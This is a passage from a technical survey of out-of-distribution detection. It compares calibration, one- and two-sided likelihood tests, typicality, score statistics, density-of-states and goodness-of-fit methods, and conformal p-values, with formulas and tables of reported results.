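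To improve both, the thesis adds unlabelled images that include OOD inputs and trains the network to be uncertain about them. This helps detection but can make the network's confidence on ID inputs too low. The complete method therefore also rejects inputs with a large predicted gap between confidence and accuracy. The thesis reports that this combination had the best ID and OOD performance of the methods compared, provided it could reject a fraction of the inputs. The gain in detection came from information about OOD data, which a calibration penalty does not provide.

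LogitNorm holds the length of the logit vector constant in the training loss, so the network cannot reduce the loss by making all its logits larger. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that it generally improved detection on their tabular data. But on the eye-disease task, the AUROC of MSP was still well below chance, at 0.352 for moderately extreme records and 0.317 for the most extreme ones.

### Comparing models is not the same as changing one

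Ray and Srivastava compared VOLTA with other methods on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The table shows seven of the methods. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and the hyperbolic classifier measures distances to the classes in a curved space.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 0.0100 | 0.802 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0185 | 0.842 |
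| Temperature scaling | 0.0268 | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.0412 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.0450 | 0.856 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 0.0920 | 0.861 |
| SWAG | 0.0935 | 0.798 |

Ray and Srivastava interpret such results as a fundamental trade-off in which methods that separate OOD data well tend to be overconfident on ID data. The numbers do not support that. Across all ten methods with complete results, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC is about 0.28, which with ten methods is indistinguishable from zero. Monte Carlo dropout has the second-lowest ECE and the third-highest AUROC. (The paper's text puts its ECE above 0.04, in contradiction to its own table.)

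The comparison cannot show whether calibration affects detection, because the methods differ in more than calibration. Energy and Mahalanobis use the same network architecture and have almost the same ECE, but their AUROCs differ by five points because they are different scores. VOLTA starts from features from a network trained on ImageNet, while the other methods learn directly from CIFAR-10 images.

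An ablation in the same study is more informative, though it had only three training runs per variant. A shallower version of the network had a higher ECE (0.0324 vs. 0.0244) and practically the same AUROC (0.8333 vs. 0.8327). Removing the adaptive temperature reduced ECE to 0.0072, while AUROC fell from 0.8327 to 0.8203, a difference within the noise. Better calibration did not come with a measurable gain in detection in either case.

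Models with better calibration may also be better at detection without one causing the other. In the study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, networks trained on MIMIC-IV, intensive-care records from a single medical centre, were more overconfident on records from elsewhere than networks trained on eICU, which pools many hospitals. The ECE was also higher on MIMIC-IV, at 5.43% against 1.81%, although these figures come from a different architecture. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on MIMIC-IV to 2.63%, but it cannot have changed the AUROC of MSP, because predicting death or survival is a two-class task. More varied training data may well improve both calibration and detection; Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that it reduces overconfidence. If it does improve both, an engineer who wants better detection should collect more varied data rather than adjust the temperature.

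### What calibrated probabilities are good for

Calibration has a better claim to help with a neighbouring problem, the detection of ID inputs that the network misclassifies. If the network is calibrated at every confidence level $c$, a prediction with that confidence is wrong with probability $1 - c$. The likelihood ratio between wrong and right predictions is then

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{wrong})}{p(c \mid \text{right})} = \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

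If a classifier is calibrated, a prediction with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, so the likelihood ratio of errors to correct predictions is proportional to (1 − c)/c. This ratio decreases as confidence rises, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, rejecting the least confident predictions is the most powerful test for errors among all tests that use only the confidence. Calibration gives no such formula for OOD inputs, because it does not determine how their confidences are distributed.

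Ray and Srivastava cite work by Xia and Bouganis, who found that many detectors that beat MSP at detecting OOD inputs are worse than MSP at separating right from wrong ID predictions. VOLTA, which has a low ECE, did well at this second task. When it could abstain on its least certain CIFAR-100 predictions, its average error rate over all levels of abstention was 12.9%, compared with 15.7% for the strongest alternative. Part of that lead comes from VOLTA's higher accuracy, 66.5% against 62.7%.

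Calibration also makes it possible to choose a confidence threshold by comparing how bad a wrong answer is with how bad it is to ask a human expert. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the best policy is to ask whenever the confidence is below 0.9. With uncalibrated probabilities, the right threshold could be any value. The 0.9 threshold controls errors but not false alarms, because calibration does not determine what share of ID inputs fall below it.

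A network calibrated on ID inputs can become overconfident when OOD inputs are added. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions on ID inputs with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are right. If 100 OOD inputs from unknown classes also receive a confidence of 0.9, the network gets all of them wrong, and accuracy at that confidence level drops to 900 out of 1,100, or about 82%. Recalibrating on a labelled sample of the mixture would correct the average, but the OOD inputs would still have the same confidence as the ID inputs, so removing them requires a statistic that differs between the two groups.

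## One-sided, two-sided and goodness-of-fit tests

We can change a detector's rejection region without changing its network or score. The log-likelihood of a generative model is the clearest example of why this matters. Rejecting every input below some threshold, the obvious choice, fails badly on some pairs of datasets because the model gives most OOD inputs higher likelihoods than the ID inputs.

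### Where a high-dimensional distribution keeps its probability

A standard Gaussian in $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions has a log density equal to a constant minus $\frac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, so its density peaks at the origin. The squared norm $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is a sum of 1,000 independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 45$. Practically every sample has a squared norm between 800 and 1,200. The origin's squared norm is 0, which is 22 standard deviations below the mean, even though the density there is $e^{500}$ times the density at a typical sample.

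The reason is volume. The distance $r$ of a sample from the origin has a density proportional to

$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The first factor is the growth in a thin shell's volume as its radius increases, and the second is the fall in density. Their product is largest at $r = \sqrt{999} \approx 31.6$, so the samples concentrate in a shell near that radius, and almost no samples lie near the density's peak.

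At a 5% false alarm rate, a test for low likelihood rejects squared norms above 1,075. It accepts the origin and ranks it as the most familiar input. A two-sided test with the same false alarm rate rejects squared norms below 914 or above 1,090, so it rejects the origin by a wide margin.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that image models behave in the same way. In earlier work with a model of the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, yet the model never generated one. Their test measures how far an input's negative log-likelihood lies from its average, the entropy $\mathbb{H}$:

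$$T_{\text{typ}}(x) = \big| -\log p(x) - \mathbb{H} \big|, \qquad \mathbb{H} = E[-\log p(x)]$$

The typicality test rejects inputs with large $T_{\text{typ}}$, the absolute difference between $-\log p(x)$ and the model's entropy, so it is a two-sided test on the likelihood. For the standard Gaussian, $T_{\text{typ}}(x) = \frac{1}{2} \big| \lVert x \rVert^2 - d \big|$, which is zero on the shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$ and, when $d = 1000$, is 500 at the origin. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test averages $-\log p$ over the batch before subtracting the entropy.

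A two-sided region needs a centre, and Nalisnick and colleagues used the model's entropy. They tried estimating it from images that the model generated, but the average over the training data worked better. For one model, switching to the training data raised the detection rate for batches of 25 pictures of letters from 0% to 100%.

Typicality may not explain why low likelihood fails as a test for out-of-distribution data. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to errors in the estimated density and shows that even a very small error can cause detection to fail. A perfect model of animals and vehicles would presumably give house numbers almost no density. If so, the typicality test detects house numbers because real models happen to overestimate the density of simple images, and they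 may not do the same on other data.

Typicality depends on coordinates, as density does. In the coordinates that make the ID data uniform, every point has the same log-likelihood, so $T_{\text{typ}}$ is zero everywhere and the test can no longer reject the point that was at the origin before the change of coordinates. Li and colleagues likewise find that typicality has much the same pathologies as density.

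### Typicality against other tests

Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with five others on batches of 2, 10 and 25 images, at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%:

- A t-test compares the mean log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training data.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods, using the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
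- Two kernel tests, maximum mean discrepancy and kernelised Stein discrepancy, compare images through the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels.
- The annulus method applies to flows, which are invertible networks that turn an image into a vector of Gaussian noise. It measures how far that vector lies from the shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

The table shows the share of batches that each test flagged for Glow, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST. The first figure in each cell is for MNIST digits and the second is for NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts. Actual false alarm rates were between 0% and 5%.

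| Test | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 14% / 8% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 100% |
| t-test | 8% / 6% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 99% |
| KS | 0% / 0% | 100% / 61% | 100% / 98% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 17% / 4% | 63% / 37% | 100% / 100% |
| Kernelised Stein discrepancy | 16% / 1% | 21% / 1% | 76% / 0% |
| Annulus | 0% / 96% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Typicality and the t-test perform almost equally because both use only the mean log-likelihood. The zeros for KS at two images are probably an artefact, because with two observations the usual large-sample formula cannot give a p-value below about 0.037, so a test at the 1% level can never reject. The annulus method detects the letters with only two images but never detects the digits. It leaves out the term in a flow's log-likelihood for how much the network stretches or squeezes volume.

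On colour photographs, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. A model trained on ImageNet flagged CIFAR-10 less often: 2% of pairs, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

Larger batches do not fix every failure of the typicality test. As the batch grows, the typicality statistic approaches the gap between the mean log-likelihoods of the OOD and ID data, so the test cannot detect OOD data if the two means are equal. For a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the log-likelihoods of NotMNIST letters overlapped almost perfectly with those of clothing, and the typicality test flagged 1% of batches at every batch size. Maximum mean discrepancy, which also uses gradients, flagged 36% of batches of two and all batches of ten. For a Glow model trained on the celebrity faces in CelebA, the full set of CIFAR images gave a lower typicality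 statistic than the full set of held-out faces.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes. The simpler explanation is again that the likelihoods overlap.

### What the second side costs

A two-sided test splits its false alarms equally between the two tails. If OOD inputs only fall on one side, the false alarms on the other side don't help detect them. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID and OOD inputs are Gaussian with the same spread but different means. Each cell in the table gives the power at a 5% false alarm rate and the AUROC.

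| Shift in standard deviations | One-sided, correct side | One-sided, wrong side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.97 |

The AUROCs obey a simple rule. Measure everything from the ID mean, and let $X$ be an OOD value and $Y$ an ID value. The two-sided test ranks the pair correctly if $|X| > |Y|$, which is the same as $(X - Y)(X + Y) > 0$. With equal spreads, the two factors are independent, and each is positive with the same probability $A$, which is the AUROC of the test that rejects large values. Both factors must have the same sign, so

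$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{two-sided}} = A^2 + (1 - A)^2$$

If a one-sided test already uses the correct side, adding the other side lowers $A$ by $(1 - A)(2A - 1)$. The loss peaks at 12.5 points when $A = 0.75$ and falls to zero as detection becomes perfect.

*The Signal in the Noise* compares the two regions using the same flow model and the same likelihoods in each row. The "expected" column shows the formula applied to the AUROC of low likelihood.

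| ID data → OOD data | Low likelihood | Two-sided, expected | Typicality, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.105 | 0.812 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.421 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| House numbers → faces | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.604 | 0.688 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.179 | 0.706 | 0.656 |

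The formula works well at the extremes but poorly in the middle, where the spreads matter more. The likelihoods of faces lie near the centre of the CIFAR-10 likelihoods and are more concentrated. Typicality therefore does worse than guessing on faces, as the test for large $|x|$ does against the narrow alternative in the nine-power example.

The same study applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow, to CIFAR-10 images. Replacing the low-likelihood test with the typicality test lowered AUROC on ten of them, raised it on eight and left one unchanged. No loss exceeded 0.10, but the largest gain, on images with reduced contrast, was 0.50. Average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. The one-sided test is the better choice for someone who expects noise, which lowers the likelihood, but someone who doesn't know what kind of inputs to expect has reason to prefer the two-sided test.

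### The score statistic

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, add a statistic that C. R. Rao proposed in 1948. In classical statistics, "score" means the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, which has nothing to do with an OOD score. The score statistic is the squared length of this gradient, measured relative to its normal variation:

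$$S = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0)^\top \, I(\theta_0)^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the test inputs, $\theta_0$ are the trained parameters, and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, the expected outer product of the gradient with itself. A large $S$ means the parameters would have to change a lot to fit these inputs. The full matrix is too big to use for a neural network, so Bergamin and colleagues replace it with the identity or an estimate of its diagonal.

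(In work on diffusion models, "score" means the gradient with respect to the input instead. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the squared length of that gradient by the curvature of the log density to measure typicality. For a standard Gaussian, the result is $\lVert x \rVert^2 / d$, which is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the origin.)

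Bergamin and colleagues use two examples to show that typicality and the score statistic can fail on different inputs. In both examples, ID data follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions and the model family consists of Gaussians with any mean. The score statistic of a batch is therefore proportional to the squared length of the sum of its data points.

In the case where typicality fails, two OOD inputs come from the ID Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates. Changing the sign of a coordinate does not change its square, so the squared norms have the same distribution as for ID inputs. But the two inputs point in similar directions. With 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of their sum averages about 3,270, compared with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 89 for ID pairs. The score statistic needs both inputs to detect this, because for one input it equals $\lVert x \rVert^2$,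 which has the same distribution as for ID inputs.

The score statistic fails on a single OOD input at the origin. The gradient there is zero, so $S = 0$, the most ordinary value possible for a test that rejects only large values. The typicality test rejects this input. But for one input in this model, the typicality statistic is $\frac{1}{2}|S - D|$, so the two tests use the same quantity and differ only in their rejection regions. A two-sided test on $S$ would also have rejected the origin.

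In trained networks the two statistics are less closely related. Bergamin and colleagues found them practically independent and combined their p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. The table shows some of the AUROCs they reported for single images. Adam and RMSProp are training algorithms.

| ID → OOD, model | Low likelihood | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
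|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, PixelCNN++ | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, Glow (Adam) | 0.122 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, Glow (RMSProp) | 0.197 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers, Glow (Adam) | 0.063 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, Glow (RMSProp) | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

The combined test beat both of its component tests in six of the ten pairings of a model with one of the two easier OOD datasets. Where one component was useless, as typicality was for Glow with RMSProp, the combined test did worse than the other component alone. Using two images instead of one raised the combined test's AUROC in the first row to 0.993.

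The two Glow models on Fashion-MNIST reach the same test log-likelihood, but the typicality test has an AUROC of 0.699 with one and 0.481 with the other. This fits Zhang's account better than an explanation based only on high-dimensional geometry, because the geometry of the data is the same for both models.

### Density-of-states estimation

With several statistics, it is often unclear which direction is suspicious for each. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the question. Their method, DoSE, asks how common a value is among training inputs and rejects rare values on any side. It estimates a density $\hat f_j$ for each statistic $T_j$ by placing a small bump on every training value, and computes

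$$\log q(x) = \sum_j \log \hat f_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

Low values count as OOD. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property.

For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-probability of the noise vector and the volume term. The parts can reveal an OOD input even when their sum is normal. Suppose they average 100 and 200 on ID inputs, each with a standard deviation of 10. An OOD input with parts 150 and 150 has the same total as the ID average, 300, but each part is five standard deviations from its mean. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, describe a similar cancellation in variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. A poor reconstruction lowers the likelihood, but an unusually probable code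 can offset this.

Adding log densities treats the statistics as independent, so it misses inputs whose values are individually common but never occur together, such as a high value of one statistic and a low value of another when the two normally rise and fall together. Morningstar and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around the training inputs in the joint space of all the statistics.

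They support the choice of statistics with a bound. For a single ID input and any density $q$,

$$P\big(|-\log q(x) - \mathbb{H}| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq \frac{\text{KL}^2 + \text{Var}(\log q)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where KL measures how far $q$ is from the true distribution. Ordinary training reduces only the KL term. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, even a perfect model leaves a variance of 500. But the bound concerns ID inputs alone, so it limits false alarms and cannot identify a powerful statistic. In practice several statistics gave indistinguishable values of the bound, which is why the method uses them all.

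Ignoring a known direction can make detection worse. Bergamin and colleagues also fed DoSE their two statistics, both of which are suspicious when large. Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than DoSE on eight of the ten pairings above.

### Goodness of fit on one input's latent values

A typicality test uses little more than the length of an image's noise vector. *The Signal in the Noise* (by Philipp Bomatter, Jack Geary and Henry Gouk) tests the whole vector. It uses a continuous normalising flow, which transforms images into noise by following a learned velocity field. If the flow is accurate, it turns an ID image into a vector of independent draws from $N(0,1)$. A $32 \times 32$ colour image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so a single image provides enough draws for a classical goodness-of-fit test.

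The KS test is the simplest. Its statistic is the largest gap between $\hat F(z)$, the share of latent values at or below $z$, and $\Phi(z)$, the standard normal cumulative distribution. In 1,000 dimensions, a gap above 0.043 is significant at the 5% level. Both of Bergamin's examples, the origin and a point with only positive coordinates, have a gap of 0.5 because none of their values are negative, whereas half should be. The test can therefore detect either example from a single image.

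Bomatter and colleagues use the Anderson–Darling statistic instead, which adds up squared gaps over the whole range and gives more weight to the tails:

$$S_{\text{AD}} = D \int \frac{(\hat F - \Phi)^2}{\Phi (1 - \Phi)} \, d\Phi$$

Neither test depends on how the values are arranged. Sorting the noise values of an ordinary image from top to bottom produces an obvious gradient but leaves $S_{\text{AD}}$ unchanged. To detect such patterns, a further statistic divides the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, by its mean. This ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher for repeated or smooth structure. The final score is the larger of the two statistics' quantiles among ID images.

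| ID data → OOD data | Typicality | DoSE | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers → faces | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On the 19 corruptions, the goodness-of-fit test averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE. It was weakest on reduced contrast, where it scored 0.60 and the typicality test scored 0.69. On Gaussian noise it scored 0.91, while a plain test for low likelihood had a perfect score. An omnibus test is somewhat less powerful than a simpler test against the alternative for which the simpler test is ideal.

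Most of the advantage over typicality comes from using more of the latent vector, since the network is the same. The rejection region contributes too. When Bomatter and colleagues combined the same two statistics with DoSE's density estimates, AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.915 on house numbers and from 0.671 to 0.615 on faces. Density estimation treats unusually small deviations from normality as suspicious, although they are not evidence of anything. (The two versions also differ in taking a sum or a maximum, so the region may not account for the whole difference.)

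The method relies on the flow turning ID images into proper noise, but the flow sometimes fails to do this. Large patches of constant background remain visible in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 images, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flags them. This problem is worse for typicality. In the test with house numbers, the images it ranked most suspicious were mainly simple CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Many statistics from a diffusion model

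Jaziri and colleagues prove that any one statistic will miss some OOD distributions. If many different inputs share the same value of the statistic, moving probability among them creates a new distribution without changing the distribution of the statistic. Any test based on that statistic then has power equal to its false alarm rate against the new distribution. This happens with the Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates when the statistic is the squared norm. They also show that two different OOD distributions can both go undetected in this way, so the statistic can't be used to distinguish them from each other either.

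Their method, DISC, uses many statistics instead. It adds noise to an image at several levels, removes it with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy image with the cleaned one. The comparisons cover pixel error, perceptual similarity, local structure, texture, frequency content and the stability of the network's internal representation. Together they form a vector, and an isolation forest fitted to ID vectors scores each new one by how few random splits separate it from the rest. The same proof applies to any vector of statistics that doesn't completely determine the input, so DISC still has blind spots, though smaller ones.

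With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.753 for pixel error alone and 0.842 for the Mahalanobis distance in a classifier. On ImageNet, DISC reached 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier score. The ImageNet margin may be due more to the OOD datasets than to the method, because the logit scores performed at chance level on them, far below their usual results on ImageNet networks.

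DISC's clearest gain is in recognising the kind of OOD input. A small network trained on its vectors identified the source of ImageNet's OOD images with 62% accuracy, compared with 34% for a network given all the classifier scores together. On CIFAR-10 the two networks were almost equal, at about 71%. DISC requires many passes through a diffusion model for every input.

### Two-sided tests for classifier scores

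Detectors built on classifiers nearly always use a one-sided region, and Gao and colleagues include it in their definition of the problem. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to the score itself, a one-sided region is right if the ratio of OOD to ID density rises steadily with the score, and a two-sided region is right if the ratio is high at both ends of the score's range.

With confidence scores, the ratio usually rises steadily, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker logits. Testing both sides would then reduce detection performance. By the formula above, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 would drop to 0.68 in its two-sided version.

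But some unfamiliar inputs produce stronger logits than familiar ones. The small digit classifier gave foreign characters higher logits than digits, so the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.056. A two-sided test would raise this to 0.89 if the scores were Gaussian with equal spread. Intensive-care records with extreme values can also produce stronger logits. In such cases, the test should use the logits rather than the softmax probability, because ID probabilities are already close to the upper limit of 1, which leaves no room for a second threshold above them.

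An unusually small distance can also suggest that an input is OOD. If 2,048 features followed a Gaussian around each class mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ID inputs would be about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64, and an input exactly at the mean would be as atypical as the origin in the first example. The OOD input halfway between front views and side views of cars also has an unusually small distance, so a one-sided distance test accepts it.

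A two-sided test can divide its false alarms unequally between the two tails. A designer who expects weak logits but wants some protection against strong ones could allow 4% false alarms on the expected side and 1% on the other. Against a shift of two standard deviations, this test has a power of 0.60 on the expected side and 0.37 on the other. An equal split gives 0.52 on both sides, and a one-sided test gives 0.64 on the expected side and almost zero on the other.

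## The null distribution and the threshold

A detector estimates its null distribution from a finite sample, the reference set. Sampling error hardly matters with 10,000 reference inputs, but with 99, a test at a nominal 5% level may flag 2% or 10% of ID inputs.

### The conformal p-value

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the reference inputs and $s$ the score of a new input. The obvious estimate of the p-value is the share of reference scores that are at least as large as $s$, but this is too small. In the earlier example with ID scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, a score of 5 gets an estimated p-value of 0, although a fifth ID input would outscore the other four one time in five. The conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new input as well:

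$$p = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \geq s\}|}{n + 1}$$

The score of 5 now has a p-value of 1/5.

The proof that this p-value is valid needs one assumption, exchangeability: if the new input is ID, every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The numerator is the rank of the new score, counted from the top. Let $l$ be $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down, so that $p \leq \alpha$ exactly when the rank is at most $l$. At most $l$ of the $n+1$ scores can have such a rank, and the new score is no more likely to be among them than any other. Therefore

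$$P(p \leq \alpha \mid \text{ID}) \leq \frac{l}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

With 99 reference inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $l$ is 5, and the test flags an input if at most four reference scores are greater than or equal to its score. If there are no ties, the false alarm rate is exactly 5%.

The proof assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the null distribution. A Mahalanobis score can therefore have the guaranteed false alarm rate even if its Gaussian model is wrong. But the reference inputs must not have been used to train the network or fit the score. Suppose training images have scores that follow $N(0,1)$, while fresh ID images score half a standard deviation higher because the network has not been trained on them. A 5% threshold taken from the training images then flags 12.6% of the fresh ones.

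Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that with $n$ reference inputs, a conformal p-value can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, however strange the input. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 reference inputs before it can flag anything, one at 1% needs 99, and one at 0.1% needs 999.

Nor does validity imply power, since even a random score has valid p-values.

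### The false alarm rate of one reference set

The guarantee is marginal, meaning the 5% is an average over reference sets as well as new inputs. A deployed detector uses one reference set, so its actual false alarm rate may be higher or lower.

For independent scores from a continuous distribution, the realised rate has a known distribution. The test flags every input that scores above the $l$-th highest reference score. Replace each reference score by the probability that a new ID input exceeds it. The results are $n$ independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the realised false alarm rate $F$ is the $l$-th smallest of them. This gives

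$$F \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n + 1 - l), \qquad \text{Var}(F) = \frac{l\,(n+1-l)}{(n+1)^2 (n+2)}$$

with mean $l/(n+1)$. The table shows the result at a nominal 5%.

| Reference inputs | Standard deviation | Central 95% range of the realised rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 99 reference inputs, about 45% of reference sets lead to a false alarm rate above 5%.

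Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with about 530,000 extra images. They split the extra images into 53 reference sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had almost exactly the predicted parameters.

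### A guarantee for the reference set in hand

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which they call calibration-conditional. They pass the p-value through an increasing function $h$, chosen so that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the reference set,

$$P\big(h(p) \leq t \mid \text{ID, this reference set}\big) \leq t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The user accepts a risk $\delta$ of an unlucky reference set. With any other, no level has more false alarms than it should.

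If only the 5% level matters, we can use the Beta distribution to lower $l$ until $F$ exceeds 5% with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 10\%$, $l$ falls from 50 to 41 with 999 reference inputs and from 5 to 2 with 99, giving average false alarm rates of 4.1% and 2%. Lowering $l$ also means detecting fewer OOD inputs. When OOD scores are shifted by two standard deviations, the detection rate falls from 64% at a 5% false alarm rate to 48% at 2%.

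Covering all levels at once costs more, and the amount depends on $h$. The simplest choice comes from a classical bound on the error of an empirical distribution, known by the initials DKWM, and adds the same amount to every p-value:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 reference inputs and $\delta = 10\%$, the correction adds 0.039 to each p-value, so only inputs with an original p-value of 0.011 or less remain significant at 5%. A correction based on the Simes inequality adds less to small p-values, where decisions are usually made. Its formula gives a cut-off of 0.033 in the same example. Novello and colleagues prefer a Monte Carlo version, which stays close to the Simes correction for small p-values and is tighter for larger ones.

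Since $h$ is increasing, the correction amounts to a stricter threshold, and Bates and colleagues report that fewer outliers are detected on average when it is applied. Losing those detections is acceptable when someone must certify one particular detector. A team that redraws its reference set every week could use the marginal guarantee instead, because its false-alarm rate averages out over the weeks.

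### Conformal AUROC and FPR

Benchmarks estimate false alarm rates from finite samples too. Novello and colleagues replaced each false alarm rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound that holds for the whole curve with probability $1 - \delta$. They called the area under the new curve the conformal AUROC. They applied it to the OpenOOD benchmark with ResNet-18 networks and $\delta = 1\%$. The table gives near-OOD results in percent, before and after correction. Their FPR95 counts OOD inputs as positive, so the last column is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

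| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | False alarms at 95% power, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.68 → 86.56 | 80.42 → 78.93 | 53.57 → 55.80 |
| Energy | 86.93 → 85.90 | 80.84 → 79.36 | 67.54 → 69.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.72 → 85.49 | 58.79 → 56.85 | 46.22 → 48.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.70 → 89.69 | 80.25 → 78.79 | 34.54 → 36.65 |

Novello and colleagues consider one or two points significant because new methods often lead by a fraction of a point. That is a fair warning about any single score, but it applies less to comparisons, because all the scores in a column use the same ID images and an unlucky sample tends to raise or lower them together. In all six pairings of ID data with near- or far-OOD data, the best of the 18 methods they tested was the same before and after correction. The correction does not account for two other sources of error, the choice of OOD images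 and the randomness of training.

The correction can be large when the test set is small. On the fraud data in ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark with many small datasets, correcting at $\delta = 5\%$ lowered the AUROC of a one-class support vector machine from 0.91 to 0.63 and that of an isolation forest from 0.90 to 0.77.

### One null distribution for each class

With a single reference set, the conformal p-value only rescales the score, so it can create ties between inputs but cannot reverse their order. For example, 99 reference inputs allow only 100 different p-values, and every input that scores above all 99 gets the same one.

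Separate null distributions can reorder inputs, as in the example of small and large boxes. For classifiers, the usual version compares an input only with reference inputs that have the same predicted class $c$:

$$p_c = \frac{1 + |\{i : c_i = c,\; s_i \geq s\}|}{n_c + 1}$$

Here $c_i$ is the predicted class of reference input $i$, and $n_c$ is the number of reference inputs predicted as $c$.

Suppose the score is one minus the MSP, and a reference set of 1,000 inputs contains 100 predicted cars and 100 predicted cats. A new input that the network labels "car" scores 0.10. Since 299 reference inputs score at least that high, its shared p-value is 0.30. But the network's confidence is usually very high for predicted cars, and only one of the 100 reaches 0.10, so the class-conditional p-value is 2/101, or 0.02. Another new input, labelled "cat", scores 0.30. If 49 reference inputs, including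 24 predicted cats, score at least that high, its shared p-value is 0.05 and its class-conditional p-value is 0.25. The input labelled "cat" is therefore the more suspicious of the two under the shared null distribution, but the less suspicious under the class-conditional ones.

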